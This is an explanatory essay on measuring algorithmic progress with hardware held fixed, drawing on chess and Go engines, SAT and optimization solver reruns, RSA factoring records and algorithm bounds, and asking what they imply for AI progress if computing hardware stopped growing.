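# Algorithmic Progress at Fixed Hardware: Chess, SAT Solving, Optimization and What They Suggest for AI

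## Measuring software progress with the hardware held constant

Algorithmic progress is improvement in what software achieves per unit of computation. It includes new mathematical methods, more efficient code and better settings, but not faster chips. The most direct way to observe it is to run an older and a newer program on the same tasks and the same machine, which is called a fixed-hardware comparison. Enough old programs survive in chess, logic solving and mathematical optimization for these comparisons to span decades.

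These records also bear on how far AI capability could rise through better software alone if research labour became abundant but the total computing hardware available for AI stopped growing. Research labour is the thinking and coding that go into research, whether people or AI systems supply it. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and this labour could become abundant if they did nearly all of it. Hardware that has stopped growing in total is called a frozen compute stock. Economists have begun to model the problem. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks when AI progress could keep accelerating with compute and human labour both fixed.

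The history of AI gives little direct evidence of software progress at fixed hardware, because its software improved while its hardware grew. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) say that the compute budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year. They suspect that much of what looks like steady progress from new ideas is an effect of that growth.

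This is why older fields are of interest. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment, acknowledges that chess is not the domain most relevant to future AI. But chess has an unusually long record and a consistent measure of performance, and if doubling research effort doubled performance in several different domains, that would be some evidence about neural networks too. One commenter objected that choosing chess introduces a selection effect. For some problems a single paper has cut the computation by twenty orders of magnitude, and for others nearly all the gains since the early days of computing came from hardware. The objection is sound, because a field acquires a decades-long record only if its problem stays hard and researchers keep making progress on it. The recorded fields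 are therefore probably not typical, and the rate of progress in one is a poor forecast for another.

### The programs and the yardsticks

A SAT solver determines whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A hundred variables allow about 10³⁰ assignments, too many to try one by one. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Since the late 1990s, the leading solvers have also turned each contradiction into a new constraint, which keeps them from trying the same failed combination of values again.

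A linear programming (LP) solver finds the values that minimize or maximize a linear quantity, such as total cost, within linear constraints, such as a factory's capacity. In mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), some variables, such as the number of trucks to dispatch, must be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. A MILP solver splits the problem into cases and uses bounds to discard those that cannot contain the best answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists several other techniques, including cutting planes (added constraints that rule out fractional solutions) and simplifying the problem before the search begins, and attributes the speed of current solvers to decades of small gains across all of them.

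A chess engine searches through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force. Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts their shares of the points when they play each other. Equally rated players should split the points evenly, while a player rated 200 higher should take about 76 percent and one rated 400 higher about 91 percent.

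Success in these fields comes in seconds, in problems solved or in rating points. The speed-up factor puts them on one scale: it is the number of times less computation the newer software needs for the same result. Chess requires a conversion first. If doubling an engine's thinking time adds 70 Elo points, then new software that plays 210 points better on the same machine is worth three doublings, a factor of eight. (The conversion is rough, because each further doubling tends to add fewer points than the last.)

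Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, brought this way of measuring to machine learning. Computer scientists judge a sorting algorithm by how the number of operations grows with the length of the list, but machine-learning papers tended to report a higher score and ignore the computation needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown therefore fixed the score at the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and counted the operations that later networks needed in training to match it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, similarly define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability.

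The result of any such measurement depends on the choice of benchmark set, the fixed collection of tasks on which the programs compete. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, rejected a collection from the early 1990s because a modern solver finished almost every problem in it within a second. They also rejected recent competition problems, some of which were too large for a computer from 1999. They chose 200 problems that both generations of solver could at least attempt, and their result holds for problems like those. *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* gives the same caution about a comparison of LP solvers.

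Time limits also affect the measurement. In one series of solver tests that Hernandez and Brown describe, runs were stopped at 30,000 seconds per problem, so even a run that would have taken a year was recorded as 30,000 seconds. Older solvers presumably hit the limit more often, so the measured speed-up understates the real one. For neural networks, the corresponding choice is the target accuracy. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), replacing an easy target with a hard one can change the estimated rate of progress about tenfold.

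### Four combinations of program and machine

Comparing old and new software on one machine shows how much the software improved on that machine, but not how much hardware improved over the same years or whether the software gain would differ on another machine. A time-leap experiment addresses both questions by running old and new software on both old and new hardware, which gives four combinations. Fichte and colleagues, who took the idea from a thought experiment about MILP by Sebastian Stiller, framed theirs as a contest between two imaginary teams to solve more problems. One team ran new solvers on an old computer, and the other ran old solvers on a new computer.

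An invented example shows how to read the four cells. The old program needs n³ steps for a task of size n, and the new program needs n². In the time allowed, the old machine carries out a million (10⁶) steps and the new machine a trillion (10¹²). The table gives the largest task that each combination of program and machine can finish.

| | Old machine (10⁶ steps) | New machine (10¹² steps) |
|---|---|---|
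| Old program (n³ steps) | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
| New program (n² steps) | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |

The speed-up factor grows with the size of the task, even though neither program changes. On the old machine, the old program can complete a task of size 100 in its million steps. The new program needs 10,000 steps for the same task, so the factor is 100. On the new machine, the old program can complete a task of size 10,000 in 10¹² steps. The new program needs 10⁸, so the factor is 10,000. With the same 10¹² steps, the new program can complete a task of size 1,000,000. The old program would need 10¹⁸ steps for that task, so the factor is 1,000,000.

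The factor here is n³ divided by n², or n, so the improvement grows with the task, which makes it scale-dependent. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives an example from textbook algorithms. When searching for the nearest neighbour of a point, the improvement rises from 15-fold to about 4 million-fold as the input grows from a hundred items to a hundred million.

Whether hardware or software appears to contribute more can even depend on how fast both machines are. In the table, the old program on the new machine reaches size 10,000 and the new program on the old machine only 1,000, so hardware contributes more. If both machines were a trillion times faster, the ratio of their speeds would be the same, but the new program on the old machine would reach size 10⁹ and the old program on the new machine only 10⁸, so software would contribute more.

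Real programs seldom follow such neat formulas, but they show the same pattern, which is why *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches. In one, the old engine runs on the hardware of its day, and the experimenter finds the least compute with which the new engine can beat it. In the other, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the old engine gets more compute until it can compete. In the post's hypothetical example, the new engine wins with 1 percent of the old hardware, a factor of 100, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware. Part of the larger figure would reflect adaptation to bigger computers, through methods that help only with long searches or ample memory and that nobody had reason to write for the earlier machine. The smaller figure may be too low, since few people still tune engines for tiny computers.

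A new method can also be slower than the old one on small problems. Suppose the new program in the table needed 1,000 × n² steps because each stage was more elaborate. It would be ten times slower than the old program at n = 100 and ten times faster at n = 10,000.

### Rates that depend on the reference

The same issue arises in machine learning, where capability plotted against the logarithm of training compute is roughly a rising line. A better training method may shift the line sideways, saving the same factor of compute at every scale, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls scale-invariant progress. It may instead make the line steeper, so that the saving grows with compute, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates. Gundlach and colleagues therefore write the speed-up as a function, f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the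 old method with compute C. A published multiplier is the value of f at one chosen C.

Such a function can produce a measured rate of progress even when nobody invents anything. Suppose everyone adopts the n² program and never improves it, while the number of steps they can run grows tenfold a year. With C steps, the program handles tasks of size √C, and its advantage over the n³ program is also √C. Software therefore appears to improve by a factor of √10, about 3.2, every year when measured against the n³ program, but not at all when measured against last year's software. Gundlach and colleagues found that language models can behave this way: one sequence of models showed exponential progress against one older design and none against another.

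No domain therefore has a single rate of algorithmic progress. A rate such as "twofold a year" is incomplete without the scale, benchmark set and reference program used to measure it.

This complicates the use of effective compute, a quantity that AI forecasters use constantly. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software, so a thousand chips running software four times as efficient count as four thousand. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation built on the concept, acknowledges that it reduces algorithmic advances to one dimension. That leaves out how the gains depend on scale and whether an advance makes a new task possible or only reduces the compute needed for an old one. For example, distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's outputs, greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce the large model's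 abilities, but Epoch AI notes that it does not lead to more advanced ones.

### Test hardware and research hardware

"Fixed hardware" can refer to the machine used to test the finished program or to the machines used to develop it. Nearly every record of software progress fixes only the test machine. A SAT solver from 2019 may run on a computer from 1999, but its developers had twenty years of faster computers on which to try ideas, discard most of them and tune the rest. Solver research uses a good deal of experiment compute, which is computation spent on testing research ideas. Fichte and colleagues expected benchmarks of more than ten solvers to take months of running time.

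Modern chess engines can run on an ordinary PC, but they contain knowledge that came from very large computations, such as tables of solved endgames and rules for judging positions learned from huge numbers of games. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* asks experimenters comparing old and new engines to leave out any such material that the old engine's developers lacked the computing power to produce, or at least to measure its influence. Otherwise the comparison attributes gains from better hardware to human research.

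A fixed-hardware record can therefore overstate what the same researchers would have achieved if their machines had stopped improving. The record alone doesn't show by how much, but in AI the overstatement could be considerable. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances in language models needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and Gundlach and colleagues note that an idea that helps only at scale may look unremarkable in a small trial. Limits on compute would then hold back the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

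A frozen compute stock would hold both the test hardware and the research hardware constant. It would also make research labour and experiments compete for the same chips, because automated researchers run on chips too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run by dividing its effective compute for running models by the compute each copy uses. Software that runs twice as efficiently therefore doubles the research workforce on the same chips. They note that it does not double the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models if better software makes those models and the experiments more efficient in the same proportion. More labour might make up for scarce experiments through better design and a more careful choice of what to test, or it might produce ideas faster than the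 available hardware can test them.

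## Records compiled from papers and textbooks

Rerunning an old program requires a working copy, and in many fields none survives. Researchers can instead compile published contest results, tables of records, rating lists and the running-time bounds in textbooks. These compilations cover more fields than reruns do. In most of these records, though, the hardware improved along with the software, so researchers have to estimate how much each contributed.

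### Dividing past gains between hardware and software

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered records for SAT solving, games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, to learn how quickly a mind made of software might improve. Grace found that gains from software were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. This can be read on a logarithmic scale: if hardware became 1,000 times faster over some period, software would have contributed a further factor of between about 30 and 1,000.

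Grace mostly recorded results and left out the effort behind them, since it is hard to find out how many hours a chess programmer worked or how many ideas came from other people. To estimate software's part, Grace subtracted what hardware had probably contributed from the total progress.

In the board game Go, the weaker player may start with extra stones, so the number of stones needed for an even game measures the gap in skill. Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. To estimate the effect of hardware, Grace used experiments that gave the same program more computation per move. In tests of MoGo, then a leading program, and the much weaker FatMan, each doubling of computation added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains as the doublings accumulated. A stone is also worth about 100 points. If computers doubled in speed every two years, hardware would then have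 supplied about 50 of the 100 points gained each year, which fits Grace's estimate that it accounted for around half of the progress. The estimate is rough because many of the ratings come from a public Go server where a program could run on any machine, and owners tended to use better machines for important tournaments.

The physics figures have a different weakness. Grace took them from a 2004 report in which Keyes and colleagues argued for large-scale scientific simulation, and Grace points out that people who want support for simulation will naturally choose favorable examples. In simulations of magnetic fusion, improvements other than hardware contributed about as much speed as hardware did. For simplified models of magnets, faster computers contributed three orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, and better theory and algorithms contributed seven more. Contests are better evidence,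 because the organizers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. In SAT competitions, Grace found gains of only 5 to 15 percent a year, well below those in surveys of problems picked after the fact.

Even the rating lists are noisy. All the progress on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008, when the association moved some programs to faster computers and a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other lists rose sharply at about the same time without a change of hardware, so the engine must explain part of the jump. One of those two lists dropped by about 200 points in 2012, although the older engines were still available, which suggests that its keepers had changed their method.

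Despite the noise, Grace concluded that improvement tends to be incremental and fairly smooth on the scale of years. Chess engines, for example, gained about 50 Elo points a year between 1985 and 2007. Their progress may look smooth partly because a rating combines many games and many small changes to a program, and because the hardware improved steadily. Progress looks less even in coarser records, such as those of the Ing Challenge, in which the best Go program of the year played strong teenagers with a handicap in its favour. The smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but in another period it did not change for three years.

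Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gave hardware much more of the credit. They collected the performance and computing power of systems in five domains and fitted a straight line in each:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The slope b is the gain in performance associated with a tenfold increase in computing power. R² is the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

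| Domain | Data points | Change with ten times the computing power | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | +242 Elo | 88% |
| Go | 104 | +246 Elo | 49% |
| Weather prediction, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 per forecast | error down by 0.30 to 0.36 °F | 73 to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | +6.7 on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | +43 percentage points in drilling success | 85% |

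Because the relationship is logarithmic, linear gains need exponentially more computing power. An engine that gains 242 points from ten times the computation needs a hundred times the original amount to gain another 242 and a thousand times to gain 242 more.

Some of these data are sparse. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding but could extract computing figures for only five systems. For oil, they planned to study four companies but kept only BP. They also removed a time trend from BP's results because drilling gets harder as the easy sites run out. The 85 percent therefore applies only to the remaining variation.

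The more important limitation is that computing power is the regression's only explanatory variable, so the fitted slope also includes the effect of anything that rose in step with it. Suppose that hardware and software each added 20 Elo points a year while computing power grew tenfold every seven years. Performance would rise by 280 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, and R² would be 100 percent. Yet a fixed program moved to a machine ten times faster would gain only 140 points. In general, if performance is β log₁₀C + σt and log₁₀C grows by g a year, the fitted slope is β + σ/g, where σ/g is software's contribution.

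The chess data allow a rough correction. Computing power grew by 38 percent a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude, and engines gained 37.6 Elo points a year. At the fitted slope of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, hardware accounts for 34 of those points, about nine tenths. The slope for a fixed program is probably lower. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, expected 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed. Grace cites a comparison of engines in which doubling the number of machines gave 30 to 60 points, equivalent to 100 to 200 for a tenfold increase. With a slope of 100 to 200, hardware would account for 14 to 28 of the 37.6 points, a range that includes Grace's estimate of one half.

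R² also doesn't measure hardware's share of the improvement. It is only 49 percent here because Go programs with similar computing power differed so much in strength. The programs' computing power doubled every year after 1990, which at 246 Elo points per tenfold increase comes to about 74 points a year. Over a somewhat longer period, the programs gained 84 points a year on average, so by this estimate computing power accounts for most of the trend.

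Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading with two arguments. Engineers in these fields run experiments, such as letting a weather calculation that normally takes one hour run for two, and find that the forecast improves. Owners have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on larger machines, which they would be unlikely to do without evidence of a benefit. These arguments are good reasons to believe that extra computing power helps, but they don't show that it helps by as much as the historical slope implies. For weather, Thompson and colleagues credit computing power together with the algorithms needed to use it.

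The two studies are compatible because Thompson and colleagues describe how closely performance followed the computing power in use, while Grace tried to estimate what hardware would have achieved alone. The contributions of hardware and algorithms also overlap, because some methods are useless without a machine fast enough to run them. Doubling the resolution of a weather model takes about eight times the computation, so a method designed for a fine grid would have been little use on a computer from the 1970s. Most of the gain requires both the faster computer and the better method, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit between them.

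If the compute stock is frozen, the logarithmic relationship between computing power and performance may matter more than the shares of past progress attributed to hardware and software. If better software acts like additional computing power, it has the same diminishing returns, and a tenfold gain in efficiency adds the same 242 Elo points as a machine ten times faster. To keep performance rising linearly after hardware stopped growing, software efficiency would have to grow exponentially, and faster than before, to replace the lost hardware growth.

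### Factoring large numbers

RSA encryption is secure because it is hard to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of such products as a challenge, and the list has been used to track factoring records ever since. Grace found that the largest number factored had grown from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or 5.5 digits a year. But the processor time used to set a record had grown about ten-thousandfold since 1990, because the challenge set no limit on it. Grace suggested comparing the time spent on each record with the expected time for a number of that length, but could not find a reasonable estimate of the expected time.

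The general number field sieve, the algorithm behind the recent records, offers one. Its user first chooses a pair of polynomials suited to the number N. The sieving stage then collects billions of relations, which are pairs of values that both break down into small primes. Finally, linear algebra on an enormous matrix finds a combination of relations that reveals the factors. For large N, the number of steps grows roughly as

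exp[(64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

The formula predicts that RSA-250, which has 250 digits, should take about 2.7 times as much work as RSA-240. *RSA-240 Factored* (2019) reports that the main stages of RSA-240 took 900 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports about 2,700 for RSA-250, on the same type of processor a few months later. That ratio of three is close enough to the prediction to make the formula a usable yardstick.

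The same campaign produced a rare comparison on similar hardware. Besides factoring RSA-240, the team solved a 795-bit discrete logarithm, a related problem for which the sieve's work grows in the same way. Collecting the relations took 25 percent less time than for the 768-bit record of 2016, although the formula predicts more than twice as long. This implies that the software became about three times as fast in three years.

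The next record came six years later, on September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260. Hall's *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* quotes Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, as expecting RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250, which would be about 8,100 core-years. Lu used about 4,900 GPU-days, or days of work by a single graphics processing unit, a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, by kjfriedo, summarizes Lu's account and lists 643 GPU-days for choosing the polynomials, 3,813 for sieving and 467 for linear algebra.

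Lu used the established algorithm and started from existing code, the open-source package CADO-NFS, which had also factored RSA-240. Lu moved the computationally heavy stages to GPUs and optimized them with the help of Devin, Cognition's AI coding agent. Lu estimates that the practical cost of sieving fell about tenfold compared with the best publicly known methods.

Sixteen days later, Weis published a similar result. *RSA-896* (2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit number, which Weis found with Anthropic's model Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis is a researcher at Anthropic and used idle GPUs. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude helped adapt existing software, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Lu's effort took 4,900 GPU-days, or 13.4 GPU-years, and the formula predicts 2.6 times as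 much work for RSA-896, or about 35 GPU-years. The two efforts were therefore about equally efficient, if their GPUs were comparable.

The published figures do not show how much of the tenfold saving came from software. They compare old code on ordinary processors with new code on GPUs, which are only two of the four combinations in a time-leap experiment. The old code could not use GPUs for these stages, and separating the effect of the rewriting from that of the newer chips would require testing the new code on GPUs from 2020. Counting machines doesn't help either, because one GPU did the work of about 600 cores but is a far larger device than a core. Cost is a fairer measure, though it depends on the price of a core. Lu valued the computation at about $414,000. The expected 8,100 core-years would cost about $0.7 million at one cent per core-hour and $3.6 million at five cents, so the total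 saving could range from less than twofold to almost ninefold.

None of the saving came from a new factoring algorithm. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks the state of RSA, lists a third number factored in 2026, RSA-270, and attributes all three results to faster engineering. GPUs had been common for years by then, so the long wait may have been due less to chips than to a shortage of people willing to rewrite difficult code for a challenge with no prize. Coding agents reduce that shortage. AI systems have also worked on the attacks themselves. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

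### Progress in proven bounds

Mathematical bounds make it possible to compare algorithms without considering hardware. For many problems, computer scientists have proved how many steps an algorithm needs on the worst possible input of size n, and a new algorithm with a smaller bound is an improvement whatever machine runs it. Sherry and Thompson collected these bounds from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and sorted the algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. They included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes chess engines and neural networks.

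To turn bounds into a yearly rate, they chose an input size, divided the old number of steps by the new one, and spread the result over the years:

yearly improvement = (old steps / new steps)^(1/t) − 1

One of their algorithm families finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first algorithm, from 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers, and by 1982 another took about n. For a list of 1,000 numbers, this is a millionfold improvement, or 41 percent a year when spread over 40 years. For a list of a million numbers, the same discoveries give a factor of 10¹², or 100 percent a year. All of the progress happened within five years, so the annual rate doesn't help predict progress over the next five.

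Sherry and Thompson compared these rates with the growth in processor performance between 1978 and 2017, as measured by a standard benchmark.

| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only at an input size of about a trillion. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large inputs, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, typically because the number of steps fell from exponential to polynomial.

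Half of the families did not improve, which suggests that the fields with long records may be untypical. Some of these families cannot improve. For example, any method that sorts by comparing items needs on the order of n log n comparisons, and several textbook methods already achieve that. In the 1970s, 34 percent of the known families improved, but the share was lower in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that researchers may have reached the optimum in some families and used up the easier ideas in others, or turned to approximate methods.

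In these data, algorithms improve in rare, large steps, while hardware improves smoothly. Grace found smooth progress because working programs accumulate many gains that don't appear in theorems, such as better code, better tuning and rules of thumb that usually help.

A bound leaves out constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 1,000n steps has the same bound as one that takes 2n. The best-known example of large constants is in matrix multiplication, where the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors have excellent bounds but constants so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation. To check whether such constants were common, they reconstructed the full number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families, and found that the constants had hardly grown. They caution that the remaining families may be worse, because complicated algorithms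 tend to have large constants and their steps are the hardest to count.

Sherry and Thompson also leave out performance on typical inputs. Quicksort needs about n² steps on its worst inputs but about n log n on typical ones, and programmers have chosen it for decades over methods with better worst-case guarantees. Savings in memory and the use of parallel processors are also excluded, so their definition does not count moving the number field sieve to GPUs as progress.

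Two results from late 2026 show how far a bound can be from a running time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables in each constraint, grows exponentially with the number of variables n. Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that an OpenAI model refuted it in October with a proof that a computer has checked. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026) published another refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, where 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. A Claude model found the paper's core algorithm without human input.

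That is a major change in theory, but it may not make any practical formula easier to solve. Suppose an older algorithm takes 2^(0.4n) steps and a new one takes 2^(10n/log₂n). The new exponent is smaller only when log₂n exceeds 25, which means more than 33 million variables. At that size both algorithms need about 2 to the power of 13 million steps, far too many for any computer to finish. The numbers are invented, but they are consistent with a 2^o(n) bound. Practical SAT solvers already handle many large formulas because formulas from industry are seldom close to the worst case.

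The other result concerns the minimum spanning tree problem, in which each possible link in a network has a weight and the task is to connect every point using the set of links with the lowest total weight. On November 23, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a deterministic algorithm whose number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, relays their statement that an OpenAI model generated the main ideas. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades, but there was little left to gain in practice. The best previous deterministic bound exceeded a linear one by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network a computer could store, and a randomized algorithm from the 1990s already ran in linear expected time.

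Neither algorithm is yet known to run faster than the programs in ordinary use. For spanning trees, the usual textbook method sorts the links by weight, which takes roughly m log₂m steps for m links, or about 30 steps per link for a billion links. A linear algorithm that took 100 steps per link would take more than three times as long, and it would match the sorting method only on networks with about 2¹⁰⁰ links.

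## SAT solvers rerun on the same machines

SAT solvers became fast in practice long before an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. For three decades, developers improved the solvers' search methods and code while working on formulas that engineers and mathematicians needed to solve. Many old solvers survive, and two groups have rerun them alongside newer ones. Fichte and colleagues used two machines built twenty years apart. The other group ran every solver in a collection called the SAT Museum on one type of machine.

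### Learning from contradictions

A SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which offers several conditions and requires at least one to hold. In this small example, ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

1. ¬c ∨ d
2. ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ e
3. ¬c ∨ ¬e
4. c ∨ f
5. c ∨ ¬f

There is also a variable b, which in a real formula would appear in other clauses.

The older method, known as DPLL after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, dates from the early 1960s. It combines backtracking with propagation. In propagation, when all but one of a clause's conditions have failed, the last one must hold, so the solver sets that variable without guessing. If the solver guesses in alphabetical order and tries "true" first, it makes a, b and c true. Clause 1 then forces d to be true and clause 2 forces e to be true, but clause 3 requires e to be false. The solver goes back to its latest guess and makes c false, but now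 clauses 4 and 5 require opposite values of f. It goes back further, makes b false, and reaches the same two contradictions, although b had nothing to do with either. It then makes a false and finds a solution. With twenty variables like b between a and c, it would reach about two million contradictions before making a false.

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) avoids the repetition by working out why a contradiction occurred. Clause 3 failed because c and e were both true. Clause 2 had made e true because a and d were true, and clause 1 had made d true because c was. So a and c cannot both be true, and the solver adds this as a new clause, ¬a ∨ ¬c. Since b played no part, the solver also drops its guess about b and returns directly to a. With a true, the new clause makes c false, clauses 4 and 5 cannot both be satisfied, and the same analysis shows that c must be true in any solution.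 Propagation then makes d true, e false and a false. The solver finishes after two contradictions, however many variables like b there are.

### Making the search practical

Clause learning first appeared in the solver Grasp in the 1990s, but it needed better code before it helped on large formulas. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) traces the techniques that followed. Two of the most important came from the solver Chaff in 2001.

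One was watched literals, which speed up propagation, the step on which solvers usually spend most of their time. A simple solver inspects every clause that a new assignment might affect. Chaff watched only two conditions in each clause. As long as neither has failed, the clause cannot force an assignment, so the solver can ignore it. In a clause with fifty conditions, 48 can fail before the solver needs to look at it. The watched conditions also need no updating when the solver backtracks, because backtracking only withdraws assignments.

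Chaff also had a faster branching heuristic, the rule for choosing which variable to guess next. Grasp chose the guess that would satisfy the most clauses, which required a slow count at every step. Chaff gave each variable a score that rose when the variable appeared in a newly learned clause and then faded. Choosing the variable with the highest score took little time and kept the search on variables involved in recent contradictions.

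A bad early guess can still trap a solver in an unproductive part of the search, so solvers restart from time to time, abandoning their current guesses but keeping the learned clauses and the scores. RSat, which won the SAT Competition in 2007, restarted often and saved the last value of each variable, so a restart lost little of its progress. Learned clauses also pile up and slow propagation. Glucose, the winner in 2011 and 2012, was better at predicting which ones it could delete.

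Preprocessing rewrites the formula before the search begins. Its most effective form removes a variable x by combining each clause that contains x with each clause that contains ¬x. For example, x ∨ a and ¬x ∨ b together imply a ∨ b, which can replace both. The solver does this only when the number of clauses does not grow. PrecoSAT, the winner in 2009, also simplified the formula during the search, when learned facts made further reductions possible, a technique that became known as inprocessing.

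Later solvers alternated between restarting rarely, which suits formulas that have a solution, and restarting often, which suits formulas that have none. Around 2019 the leading solvers added local search, which starts from a complete assignment and changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of violated clauses. Local search cannot prove that a formula has no solution, but its best assignments are good first guesses for the main search.

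### Old and new solvers on old and new machines

For their time-leap experiment, Fichte and colleagues used a 1999 computer with a Pentium III processor running at 467 MHz and a 2019 computer with a Xeon processor running at up to 3 GHz. Every solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of the 200 problems. The old programs were hard to find, and the source code of one, siege, appears to be lost, although working copies remain.

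| Solver | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one of these three | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of these three | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers solved an average of 94 problems on the old machine, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new machine. A new solver beat an old one in eight of the nine possible pairings. The two groups tied at 124 when counting every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

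Better software and better hardware together added more than the sum of their separate gains. Old solvers on the old machine solved 53 problems on average. Better software alone added 41 and better hardware alone added 27, so independent gains would have brought the average to about 121, but new solvers on the new machine averaged 191. Some of the surplus may come from the choice of problems. The benchmark set contains mostly problems of medium difficulty, so a solver that becomes fast enough for the middle of the range gains many at once. But better methods also make better use of a fast machine. If each extra variable doubles the work of a search, a machine 32 times as fast can handle only five more variables in the same time, whereas a method whose work grows more slowly gains more than five.

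Solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, without special tricks for the hardware, support this explanation. His DPLL solver solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one, so twenty years of hardware progress did not help it. His CDCL solver, which adds clause learning, went from 31 to 98. Clause learning therefore looks like a scale-dependent improvement, one that helps much more on the faster machine. Preprocessing also appears to be scale-dependent, since it did not help the DPLL solver on the old machine but raised its total from 4 to 45 on the new one.

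The best program also depends on the machine. MapleSat won the 2019 SAT Race, a smaller version of the competition, and solved the most problems on the 2019 computer. On the 1999 computer, the three new solvers ranked in reverse order, with MapleSat last. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected MapleSat's data structures, its policies for learning and restarts, and heavy tuning for modern hardware.

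Such tuning can be unintentional. A modern processor can carry out many instructions in the time it takes to fetch one item from main memory, so a technique that computes more to search less may speed up a solver on a 2019 machine but not on a 1999 one. Developers also choose settings by testing solvers on the machines they have. The 2016 competition winner, for example, changed its branching heuristic after 2,500 seconds, by which time a slow machine has done much less searching. Tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because CaDiCaL also relies on inprocessing and did well on the old machine.

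A score of 77 is therefore not a good estimate of what twenty years of research on 1999 machines would have produced. Researchers limited to those machines would have rejected methods that ran badly on them and tuned the rest to run well. But they would also have had far less computing power for testing their ideas, so the score could have been higher or lower than 77.

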